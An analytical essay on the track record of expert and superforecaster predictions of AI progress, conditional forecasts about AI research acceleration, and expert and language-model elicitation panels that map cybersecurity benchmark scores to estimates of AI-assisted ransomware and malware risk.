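The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel were much too cautious about a different coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, which takes its problems from programming competitions. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reported that in mid-2025 the best models solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked the experts to forecast the best score on those problems by the end of 2026 and by the end of 2030. Their median forecasts were 14% and 33%.

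Within a month or two of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute said that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the question, the top four models had each solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those four combined. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert's 14% amounts to two correct answers.

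This is a fair objection to the size of the miss, because five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58% (95% interval). The question also counts the best score of any model on any set of problems, which favours lucky results when many models take a small test. But even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the experts' forecast of 14%, so the forecast was probably too low.

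Another LEAP panellist, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above most of the panel's forecasts but still too low by either figure.

### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

Most forecasts for 2026 formally resolve at the end of December, but a forecast of the year's highest value can prove too low before then. Todd compared several LEAP forecasts with events up to October.

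| Quantity | Forecast | Actual value so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also look too cautious, because by May a model had almost reached the median expert forecast for the end of 2026. Todd, who had predicted six hours, thought in October that his forecast was on track.

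The panel's mathematics forecast shows how a score can make a forecast look better than it was. In summer 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040. If OpenAI's September result counts as a "yes", that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), even though the result came 14 years before the deadline. Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 would score 0.86. Questions with early deadlines are a harder test of whether forecasters understand the pace of progress.

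AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and, for the first time, uplift. It stopped accepting forecasts on 25 January, and nobody can score them fully until the year ends. Two of the questions now have matching prediction markets, whose rules show how hard it is to keep a measure constant for even a year. If Epoch AI changes its capabilities index, whoever resolves Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has a similar rule in case METR replaces its set of tasks.

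Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has published more detailed forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it exceeding 15 hours. About a month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. The 95% interval was wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra then raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), though she doubted that METR could measure it.

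Cotra had also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. It had probably produced a simple visual novel, and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, which was on the harder list. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and even a children's birthday party was uncertain. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

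### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Superforecasters have the most consistent record of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks, from Steinhardt's contests through the 2022 tournament, but they may be correcting for this. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster's predicted date for AI completing day-long software tasks was two years earlier than the median expert's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026, although they had started lower.

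AI experts' forecasts have been closer to the results, but they have also usually been too low. People who expect very rapid progress have made errors in both directions. Cotra overestimated results on almost every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finished 41st and 16th of 413, and both did worst on RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. Todd finds that company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18.

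Todd's article is one panellist's selection of forecasts, and a different selection might make some groups look better. Whether forecasts turn out too high or too low also depends partly on the benchmark's score when the forecast begins. Scores typically rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Todd admits treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when it was a doubling and so as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This mistake makes people too cautious about benchmarks on which AI still scores very low, such as FrontierMath before o3. SWE-Bench Verified scores had already reached 72% after o3, and respondents expected the rapid rise to continue further than it did.

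Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI's real-world effects. They underestimated revenue. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, gave the largest AI company $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. They overestimated public concern. Most expected little visible effect on total economic output or employment by now, and Todd considers them right so far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, but customers could be paying for many things other than faster AI research.

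### How much evidence there is

The scored forecasts cover dozens of questions but far fewer independent events. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If the forecast errors on the five have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, they provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent questions. The surveys also overlap in time, and several include the same benchmarks. A single year of unusually fast AI progress would make every cautious forecaster look worse, whatever their general skill.

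There are no scored forecasts of the disputed step from a benchmark level to research automation. Forecasters could predict uplift conditional on a benchmark result and then wait for that result, but they would still need to agree on how to measure uplift. Even the figures for current coding uplift collected in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) range from 1.04 to 4.

AI forecasters may not help with this step yet either. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But capability thresholds depend on conditional questions, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these first among the areas where nobody knows how well that skill will hold up.

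Cotra's forecasts show that the two kinds of judgment can be only loosely connected. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high. After the time-horizon result in February, 10% seemed about right to her again. In August she did not think the early arrival of milestones meant she should automatically raise her probabilities for such extreme events. If the dismissal scenario has not become possible by 31 December, that will be only weak evidence against her forecast. Someone who had said 2% would have given that outcome a probability of 98% instead of 90%, which favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.09.

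## What did forecasters say a benchmark result would imply about AI research?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the step that the scored forecasts leave out. Participants estimated the chance of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, then estimated it again supposing that AI had reached various levels of research ability. For one of these levels, the two groups gave nearly the same estimate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) concludes that seeing whether AI reaches that level would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration, but the survey results support a weaker conclusion.

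### Six years of progress in two

The question was whether effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require tripling the earlier pace.

Fitting six years of progress into two means tripling the pace, and because growth compounds, that means cubing the yearly growth factor. In the worked example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would have to grow 729-fold per year. Anthropic's own threshold, a doubled pace, requires 81-fold growth. If computing power still grew only threefold a year, algorithms would have to become 243 times as efficient every year, which is five ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the same fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder.

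The participants also expected any acceleration to come from better methods. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster than before. They thought the most likely area to speed up was post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text.

The question doesn't require AI to be the cause, so a sudden jump in the supply of chips would also count. The deadline is tight too, because the last two-year period that fits runs from January 2027 to December 2028. If progress kept its old pace throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast in 2028 to average three times the old pace over the two years. A forecaster could therefore be confident that automated research leads to an explosion and still give a low probability, because the automation might arrive too late.

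### Judging "the same performance"

Effective compute is easy to calculate when two models perform equally well. But a model from 2028 will do things that no model from 2026 can do, so someone has to estimate how much compute the 2026 algorithms would have needed to match it. Under the survey's definition, a hypothetical team has about three months to adapt the old algorithms to the larger amount of compute.

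Researchers usually compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. METR and the institute rejected it because it misses the gains from post-training, including those behind models that reason at length before answering. Instead, they had participants imagine a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other investigations.

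This definition of progress is sensible, but it makes the question very hard to settle. Nobody is going to run obsolete algorithms with hundreds of thousands of times the original computing power, so the panel would have to guess, and its members might disagree for the same reasons as the forecasters. An economist on the panel might value a small gain in reliability very highly because it lets a company leave the model unsupervised, while a computer scientist might think the same gain needed little extra computing power.

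Participants' written reasons suggested to METR that some had understood the terms differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. METR's summary also uses two baselines for the acceleration. Its introduction describes fitting the progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into every year, which is a baseline of roughly 2022 to 2025, but the question uses 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster in the later period, the introduction describes a harder target.

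### The answers

| Supposition | Experts' chance of threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

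The RE-Bench score in question was 1.4, which one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores. Many participants expected AI to reach the top of the benchmark by 2027 anyway, and a result that people already expect can't move them far. If A is the acceleration and S is the score, the rules of probability set a ceiling:

P(A|S) ≤ P(A) / P(S)

The 13 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) gave a 75% chance of an even higher score by late October 2027. Someone who agreed with them and gave acceleration an 8% chance could raise that estimate to at most about 11% after seeing the score.

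Other participants gave the benchmark little weight because of what it measures. One pointed out that it has few tasks and they don't change, so developers will end up training for the test, even unintentionally. Another thought it missed novelty and open-ended planning. These participants would also learn little from a failure. But someone who had been nearly certain of a high score should become noticeably more sceptical if it never came.

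By contrast, the superforecasters' median more than doubled under the condition about month-long projects. By the same calculation, a superforecaster whose forecast rose from 8% to 18% can't have thought AI had more than a 44% chance of meeting this condition.

### Does the month-long condition resolve the disagreement?

If AI beats human researchers at month-long projects, the gap between the medians shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR bases its conclusion on this narrowing, which covers only one of the two possible results.

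Suppose a typical expert and a typical superforecaster each hold their group's median views, and both give AI a 30% chance of meeting the condition. To be consistent, the expert must drop to 19.8% if AI fails to meet it and the superforecaster to 3.7%, which would leave them 16 points apart. The average gap they should expect is still 12 points, as it is for any indicator that both sides consider equally likely. If the expert instead gave AI a 60% chance of meeting the condition, and they agreed to use 45% as a compromise, the expected gap would fall to just under 10 points. On those figures the month-long test would be a useful indicator, but most of the disagreement would remain.

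The experts' median rose by only half a point, and almost all of the movement came from the other side. Such a small rise is odd if the experts regard month-long research ability as an important step towards an explosion. They may have been nearly sure that AI would meet the condition, in which case their original 20% already allowed for it. They may also have thought that an AI able to do a research project well would still be far from able to replace the people who choose the projects.

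The last row of the table favours the second explanation. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if there were agreement that AI could replace researchers, while some superforecasters doubted it even then. The two groups' forecasts therefore converged on the weaker condition, excellent month-long projects, but diverged again on this stronger one. They could have reached similar figures for the month-long projects through different reasoning. Suppose acceleration requires AI that can replace researchers. An expert might think that excellent month-long projects give a 35% chance of such AI, and that such AI gives a 60% chance of acceleration, which makes 21% overall. A superforecaster might put those chances at 60% and 30%, which makes 18%. Their forecasts would be close until AI could replace researchers, and would then differ by 30 points.

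### What a median can hide

This reconstruction treats each median as one person's opinion, but a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities do, because different people can be in the middle for different questions. For example, three experts might put the probability of acceleration at 2%, 20% and 60%, then revise these to 15%, 20.5% and 90% when they suppose that AI has mastered month-long projects. Two of the three would have changed their estimates substantially, and the average would have risen from 27% to 42%, but the median would have risen by only half a point, as it did in the pilot.

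A large shift in the median can be just as misleading. The median of ten people's answers is halfway between the fifth and sixth. If those were 6% and 10%, and the seventh was 26%, the median would be 8%. If the person at 6% then moved above 26% and the other nine kept their answers, the median would rise to 18%. So the superforecasters' whole shift could in principle have come from one person. METR describes some of the study's summary figures as fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

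The answers of eight experts also don't show much about what experts in general think. Even if METR and the institute had drawn the eight at random, a 93% confidence interval for the median of the wider group would stretch from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The organisers instead invited people with technical research experience in AI or experience of forecasting it. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done research in machine learning. The superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in the US intelligence tournament that also tested IDEA, or on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

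Later publications have nevertheless used the medians to summarize informed opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fairly cites them as evidence that experts disagree, but adds that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI does better at month-long projects. That was true only of the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an "8–20% chance" among the best evidence for acceleration. Those figures are just the two groups' medians, although they look like a range of uncertainty, and the individual answers must have spread more widely.

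The same paper quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with the pilot experts' 20%, because a system might build its successor late in 2028, too late to triple the pace for two years, or might build it no faster than people would.

Another difficulty is that participants were agreeing about a hypothetical in which AI had done better than human researchers. In reality, people would first have to agree that it had. METR's summary words the condition in three ways: parity with "top human researchers", doing better than human researchers, and being competitive with humans. An AI that matched an average researcher would meet the last condition but not the first. People would also argue about who the human researchers were, how much computing power each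 side had, and whether the projects were open-ended enough. The superforecasters changed their forecasts by ten points for an unambiguous success, and might change them very little for an ambiguous one.

### The gap that stayed open

Forecasters also estimated the probability of four extreme events in society, as rough signs that acceleration was transforming or endangering the world. These included global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the experts' median was at least 36 times as high.

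Both groups raised their estimates considerably when they supposed a threefold acceleration, but the gap between them didn't close, even when they supposed a tenfold one. The relative increases were similar, so the gap in percentage points grew. For example, if both groups had doubled their estimates from 18% and 0.5%, the gap would have grown from 17.5 percentage points to 35.

The experts reasoned that such an acceleration meant AGI, and that AGI would cause enormous changes in energy use. Superforecasters doubted that even AGI would do this, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. Their case on energy is strong, since doubling the world's energy use in a year would require adding as much supply as everything now operating provides. But AI could change society drastically without doubling energy use, so the low forecasts for energy don't necessarily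 mean that superforecasters expected ordinary life to continue. Their doubts about disasters are harder to attribute to the choice of indicator.

These answers resemble those from the adversarial collaboration on extinction, in which sceptics could accept that AI would become very capable and still see little danger. A government deciding whether to prepare for upheaval would learn more from the disagreement about AI's effects on society than from another research benchmark. METR also recommended investigating the source of that disagreement before repeating the survey with a larger and more representative group.

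Three months later, the institute's LEAP panel surveyed a much larger group about AI research, but the results it highlighted were forecasts of levels and dates. Besides the coding benchmark on which the experts were too cautious, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. The median expert also expected three companies with at most five employees to be worth $10 billion each by the end of 2032. Such figures could indicate that AI is replacing staff, but a stock-market boom would raise them too. Readers also can't tell from these forecasts what the panellists would conclude about AI research if they came true.

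### Where the conditions stood in late 2026

The RE-Bench condition is now of little interest because the people debating it turned to much longer tasks during 2026. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) had a median forecast of 1.25 for the end of 2025. The best result in Epoch AI's comparison was 1.13, which was short of 1.4.

It is debatable whether AI has met the month-long condition. In August 2025 METR wrote that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". By the following spring, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a quarter of a working month. In a separate comparison, the model made better decisions than the human researchers about what to do next in AI research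 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Models have improved quickly since then.

The condition requires projects to be open-ended as well as long. An open-ended research project could consist mostly of easily checked work or mostly of work that needs new ideas, a distinction Greenblatt makes in the Redwood Research post. The result might therefore depend on which projects are chosen.

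A proper test would also be slow. It would take twenty researchers a month each, more than a year and a half of skilled labour in total, and the company might release a better model before they finished. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The indicator that was supposed to bring the two groups closer to agreement may therefore be met without anyone being able to prove it.

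AI had not met the panel condition by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over from a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their timelines are among the shortest, so a broad panel would hardly agree that one had already arrived.

The participants have been right so far about physical computing power. In the example with ninefold yearly growth, tripling the pace of computing growth would mean a 27-fold increase every year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. All three rates are far below 27-fold, though they measure different things from the computing used to train one model.

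METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. If the newer pace were also twice the survey's older baseline and lasted through 2027, progress would have to run at four times the baseline in 2028 for the target event to happen in time. The baseline may have been slower than the pace in METR's comparison period, which would make the target easier to reach. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, the first of which came out during that period.

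In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organisation Forethought moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon in response to the new evidence, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Some of the pilot's superforecasters doubted that automation would bring so much acceleration, and an AI completing a month-long project on its own can't show whether they were wrong.

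## What happened when panels linked benchmark scores to cyber risk?

METR's pilot asked forecasters what a few hypothetical research abilities would imply. In cybersecurity, SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, has gone further and asked experts for a real-world estimate at each of several benchmark levels. The experts disagreed most about the most capable models. Some thought a model that solved hard test problems would greatly help in real attacks, while others thought the problems were too unlike real attacks to show much.

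### Five problems in two hours

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully create malware with a language model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

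The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. The difficulty of each problem can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five problems that had taken from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest problem the model could solve.

The online workshop followed the IDEA protocol and allowed 15 minutes per problem. Experts had 7.5 minutes to read about the problem and write an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss one another's estimates, and 2.5 minutes to revise their own. The researchers invited 20 people, of whom nine attended and seven answered every question. They then discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which left only five people's estimates for the three harder problems.

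Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But the experts worked in two separate groups, and the groups' average final estimates were far apart.

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
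| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest problem, the five final estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The headline range of 40% to 65% is a compromise that contains none of them.

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such hard problems. Group B replied that competition problems are isolated puzzles, but real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. Experts on research automation also disagree about whether skill at clean tasks carries over to messy work.

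The split between the groups widened after discussion on at least one problem, the four-hour one. The groups' averages were 18 percentage points apart before the discussion and 25 points apart afterwards, although the members of each group had moved closer together. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard a problem was and more on whether it resembled a real network. The researchers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, so the split wasn't due to their employers. With so few people, the split could have come from the conversations or from who happened to be in each group.

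The procedure had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems got progressively harder. They also weren't sure whether the model could solve a problem reliably or only once, or how well defended the victim was. SaferAI's later method resolves the uncertainty about reliability by having experts assume that the model solves the named problem more than nine times in ten, can also solve easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones.

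The experts' highest estimates were about hypothetical models, but soon applied to real ones. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) lists a Cybench score of 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the expert study came out, and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about a year later. The disagreement about what such scores mean remains, and nobody can say which group was right, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and companies don't always report the attacks they detect.

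### From five answers to a curve

Researchers can draw a curve through five estimates to cover every level of ability in between. Estimates from the five experts who answered throughout averaged 35% for the two-hour problem and 48% for the four-hour one. If a new model's hardest problem takes people three hours, a straight line between the two points gives about 41%. Murray and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagreed more.

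With a curve linking benchmark scores to risk, the panel doesn't have to reconvene for each new model. Readers can also see where a rise in the score matters most, which they can't with a single conditional forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but readers can't tell from the combined figure how much that result contributed.

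An average curve can still hide disagreement between groups. For the three-hour model, a line through Group A's averages gives 48%, and a line through Group B's gives 31%. Someone who saw only the combined 41% might think the experts were unsure, when each group had a fairly definite view.

### Fifty estimates per expert

SaferAI then tried to estimate the harm from whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. In each, the expected yearly harm is

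number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step.

Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five benchmark levels. Under IDEA, each estimate consists of four numbers, so two full rounds required 400 numbers from each expert, along with written reasons. The experts worked on their own time and met online between the rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. Murray and colleagues say that one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, even without the quantities that AI could hardly change.

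Some responses suggested that experts found the task difficult. They left about 13% of the written reasons blank. One expert gave an estimate only a third as large as the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five benchmark levels. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers said that experts often read a question differently without realising it, even when it covers a very narrow step.

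The nine experts' estimates moved closer together in the second round. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the answers, found that a measure of the spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. Nobody knows whether the estimates also became more accurate, since there are no true values to compare them with.

Experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about attackers, attempts and damage also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark problem. Multiplying the four factors to estimate total harm compounds these differences. If one expert's estimate is 1.5 times another's on every factor, their totals differ by a factor of about five.

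Experts also disagreed about whether a model that was excellent at coding would be better at negotiating with victims. Some pointed out that the abilities of earlier models had tended to rise together because they came mostly from training on large amounts of text. Newer models get much of their technical skill from reinforcement learning, so a high coding score may now be weaker evidence of their other abilities. The same problem arises when a coding benchmark is used to infer a model's judgment in AI research.

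Placing a real model on the curve was also awkward. The researchers used BountyBench, which tests models on real software vulnerabilities but doesn't rate their difficulty, so they ranked its 47 problems with the help of a language model. The best system they knew of had solved the problems ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest problems, though it had solved only two of those. A single difficulty scale is a poor fit for systems with such uneven abilities, and the same would probably be true for AI research tasks.

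Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. That is the right advice, particularly since the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack came from a language model.

### Language models as panellists

The ransomware study simulated five experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds. On the attack that the human experts had also assessed, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one, despite the close agreement on probabilities.

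Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly by running a full Delphi process in which language models played both the experts and the mediator who summarises their answers. Repeating the ransomware study, which Fritz had co-written, took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers first tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' scores along with descriptions of the systems and the test, and asked for the missing score. Across three cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two open-weight models did about as well,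 but a third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

Memory doesn't seem to explain these results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing the other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large. The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks, though, because the benchmark combines three kinds of task, and detecting vulnerabilities is much harder for systems than the other two. Predicting the average for each kind is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

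The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz didn't ask for ranges at a fixed confidence level, and they warn against reading them as confidence intervals. Even so, ranges that miss the true score more than half the time, as they did on the worst benchmark, are of little use in planning for a bad outcome.

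On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from Group A's by about 13 points. SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious human experts. Language models' estimates can therefore match either side of a disagreement between human experts, and a match is weak evidence that the side is right.

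The ransomware estimates diverged most on numbers of attackers and attempts. These are the medians after two rounds, supposing that AI could solve the hardest problem shown:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

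GPT-5.1's estimates imply a fourfold increase in the total, and Opus 4.1's imply a 79-fold increase. These totals are only a rough guide, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the product. The two models' written reasons covered much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, and didn't explain the difference.

Discussion among simulated experts can also create agreement that means very little, because five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Before discussion, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the first gap fell to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4.

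### The question with two readings

One large disagreement arose because the human and simulated experts interpreted a question differently. According to the ransomware study's information sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. When asked to estimate the average ransom, all the human experts took this to mean the average among victims who paid. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel included the victims who paid nothing, so they started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

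Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading how the models had reached their answers. The calculation appeared in GPT-5.1's written reasons, but Opus 4.1's error was visible only in its reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer. When they reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level, but the Opus 4.1 panel's estimate rose to 1.7 times that median at the hardest level.

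The discussion round had made the mistake worse. One simulated expert on the Opus panel had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing that the other estimates were far lower, it cut its own to $275,000, saying its answer was an outlier. The corresponding member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities. Human panels can lose a correct minority answer in the same way, which is another reason to keep the first-round estimates.

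This is a good argument for asking for written reasons and for rerunning questions after rewording them. But the researchers knew where to look because they had human answers for comparison. If a panel of models had worked alone, or if the humans had made the same mistake, the $165,000 figure might have gone straight into the estimate of total harm.

### Why benchmark predictions don't validate risk estimates

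A model can predict a missing benchmark score by comparing the system with similar systems that have taken the same test. Estimating a risk requires judging what the score means outside the test, and the other scores don't contain that information. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were almost equally accurate at predicting Cybench scores, with average errors of 4.5 and 4.9 points. But one estimated 27 criminal groups and the other 175, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong.

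Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that nobody can observe the quantities in question, and that estimates from human experts have the same limitation. They therefore treat accuracy on known scores and a sensible response to new evidence as necessary conditions. An estimator that fails either test is unreliable, but one that passes both might still be wrong. They count relevant written reasons and agreement with human experts as additional support.

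This is a reasonable way to reject bad estimators, but it can't show which of two is better when both pass but their estimates differ sixfold. Agreement with human experts is also weaker support than it seems, because nobody has scored the human estimates either and the models learned from text by people in the same field.

SaferAI has suggested more direct tests. Researchers could publish predictions before a controlled trial of how much AI helps people with cybersecurity tasks, then compare those predictions with the result. Security firms might also notice a large rise in certain kinds of attack, but Murray and colleagues warn that such a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because the models keep improving while the attacks change.

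### What research automation could borrow

A panel on research automation could copy much of this procedure. It could ask for the uplift among a company's researchers at five levels of ability, state how reliably the AI performs at each level, and publish the estimates of opposing groups as separate curves. It could also borrow a check that SaferAI used on one of its reviewers. The researchers changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. SaferAI tried this on only one person, but it is an easy way to find out whether experts are examining the figures they receive.

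AI's uplift is easier to measure in research than in cybercrime, because a company can run a trial among its own staff but nobody can run one among criminals. If the company agreed to publish the result, researchers could score estimates for a level that AI will soon reach within months.

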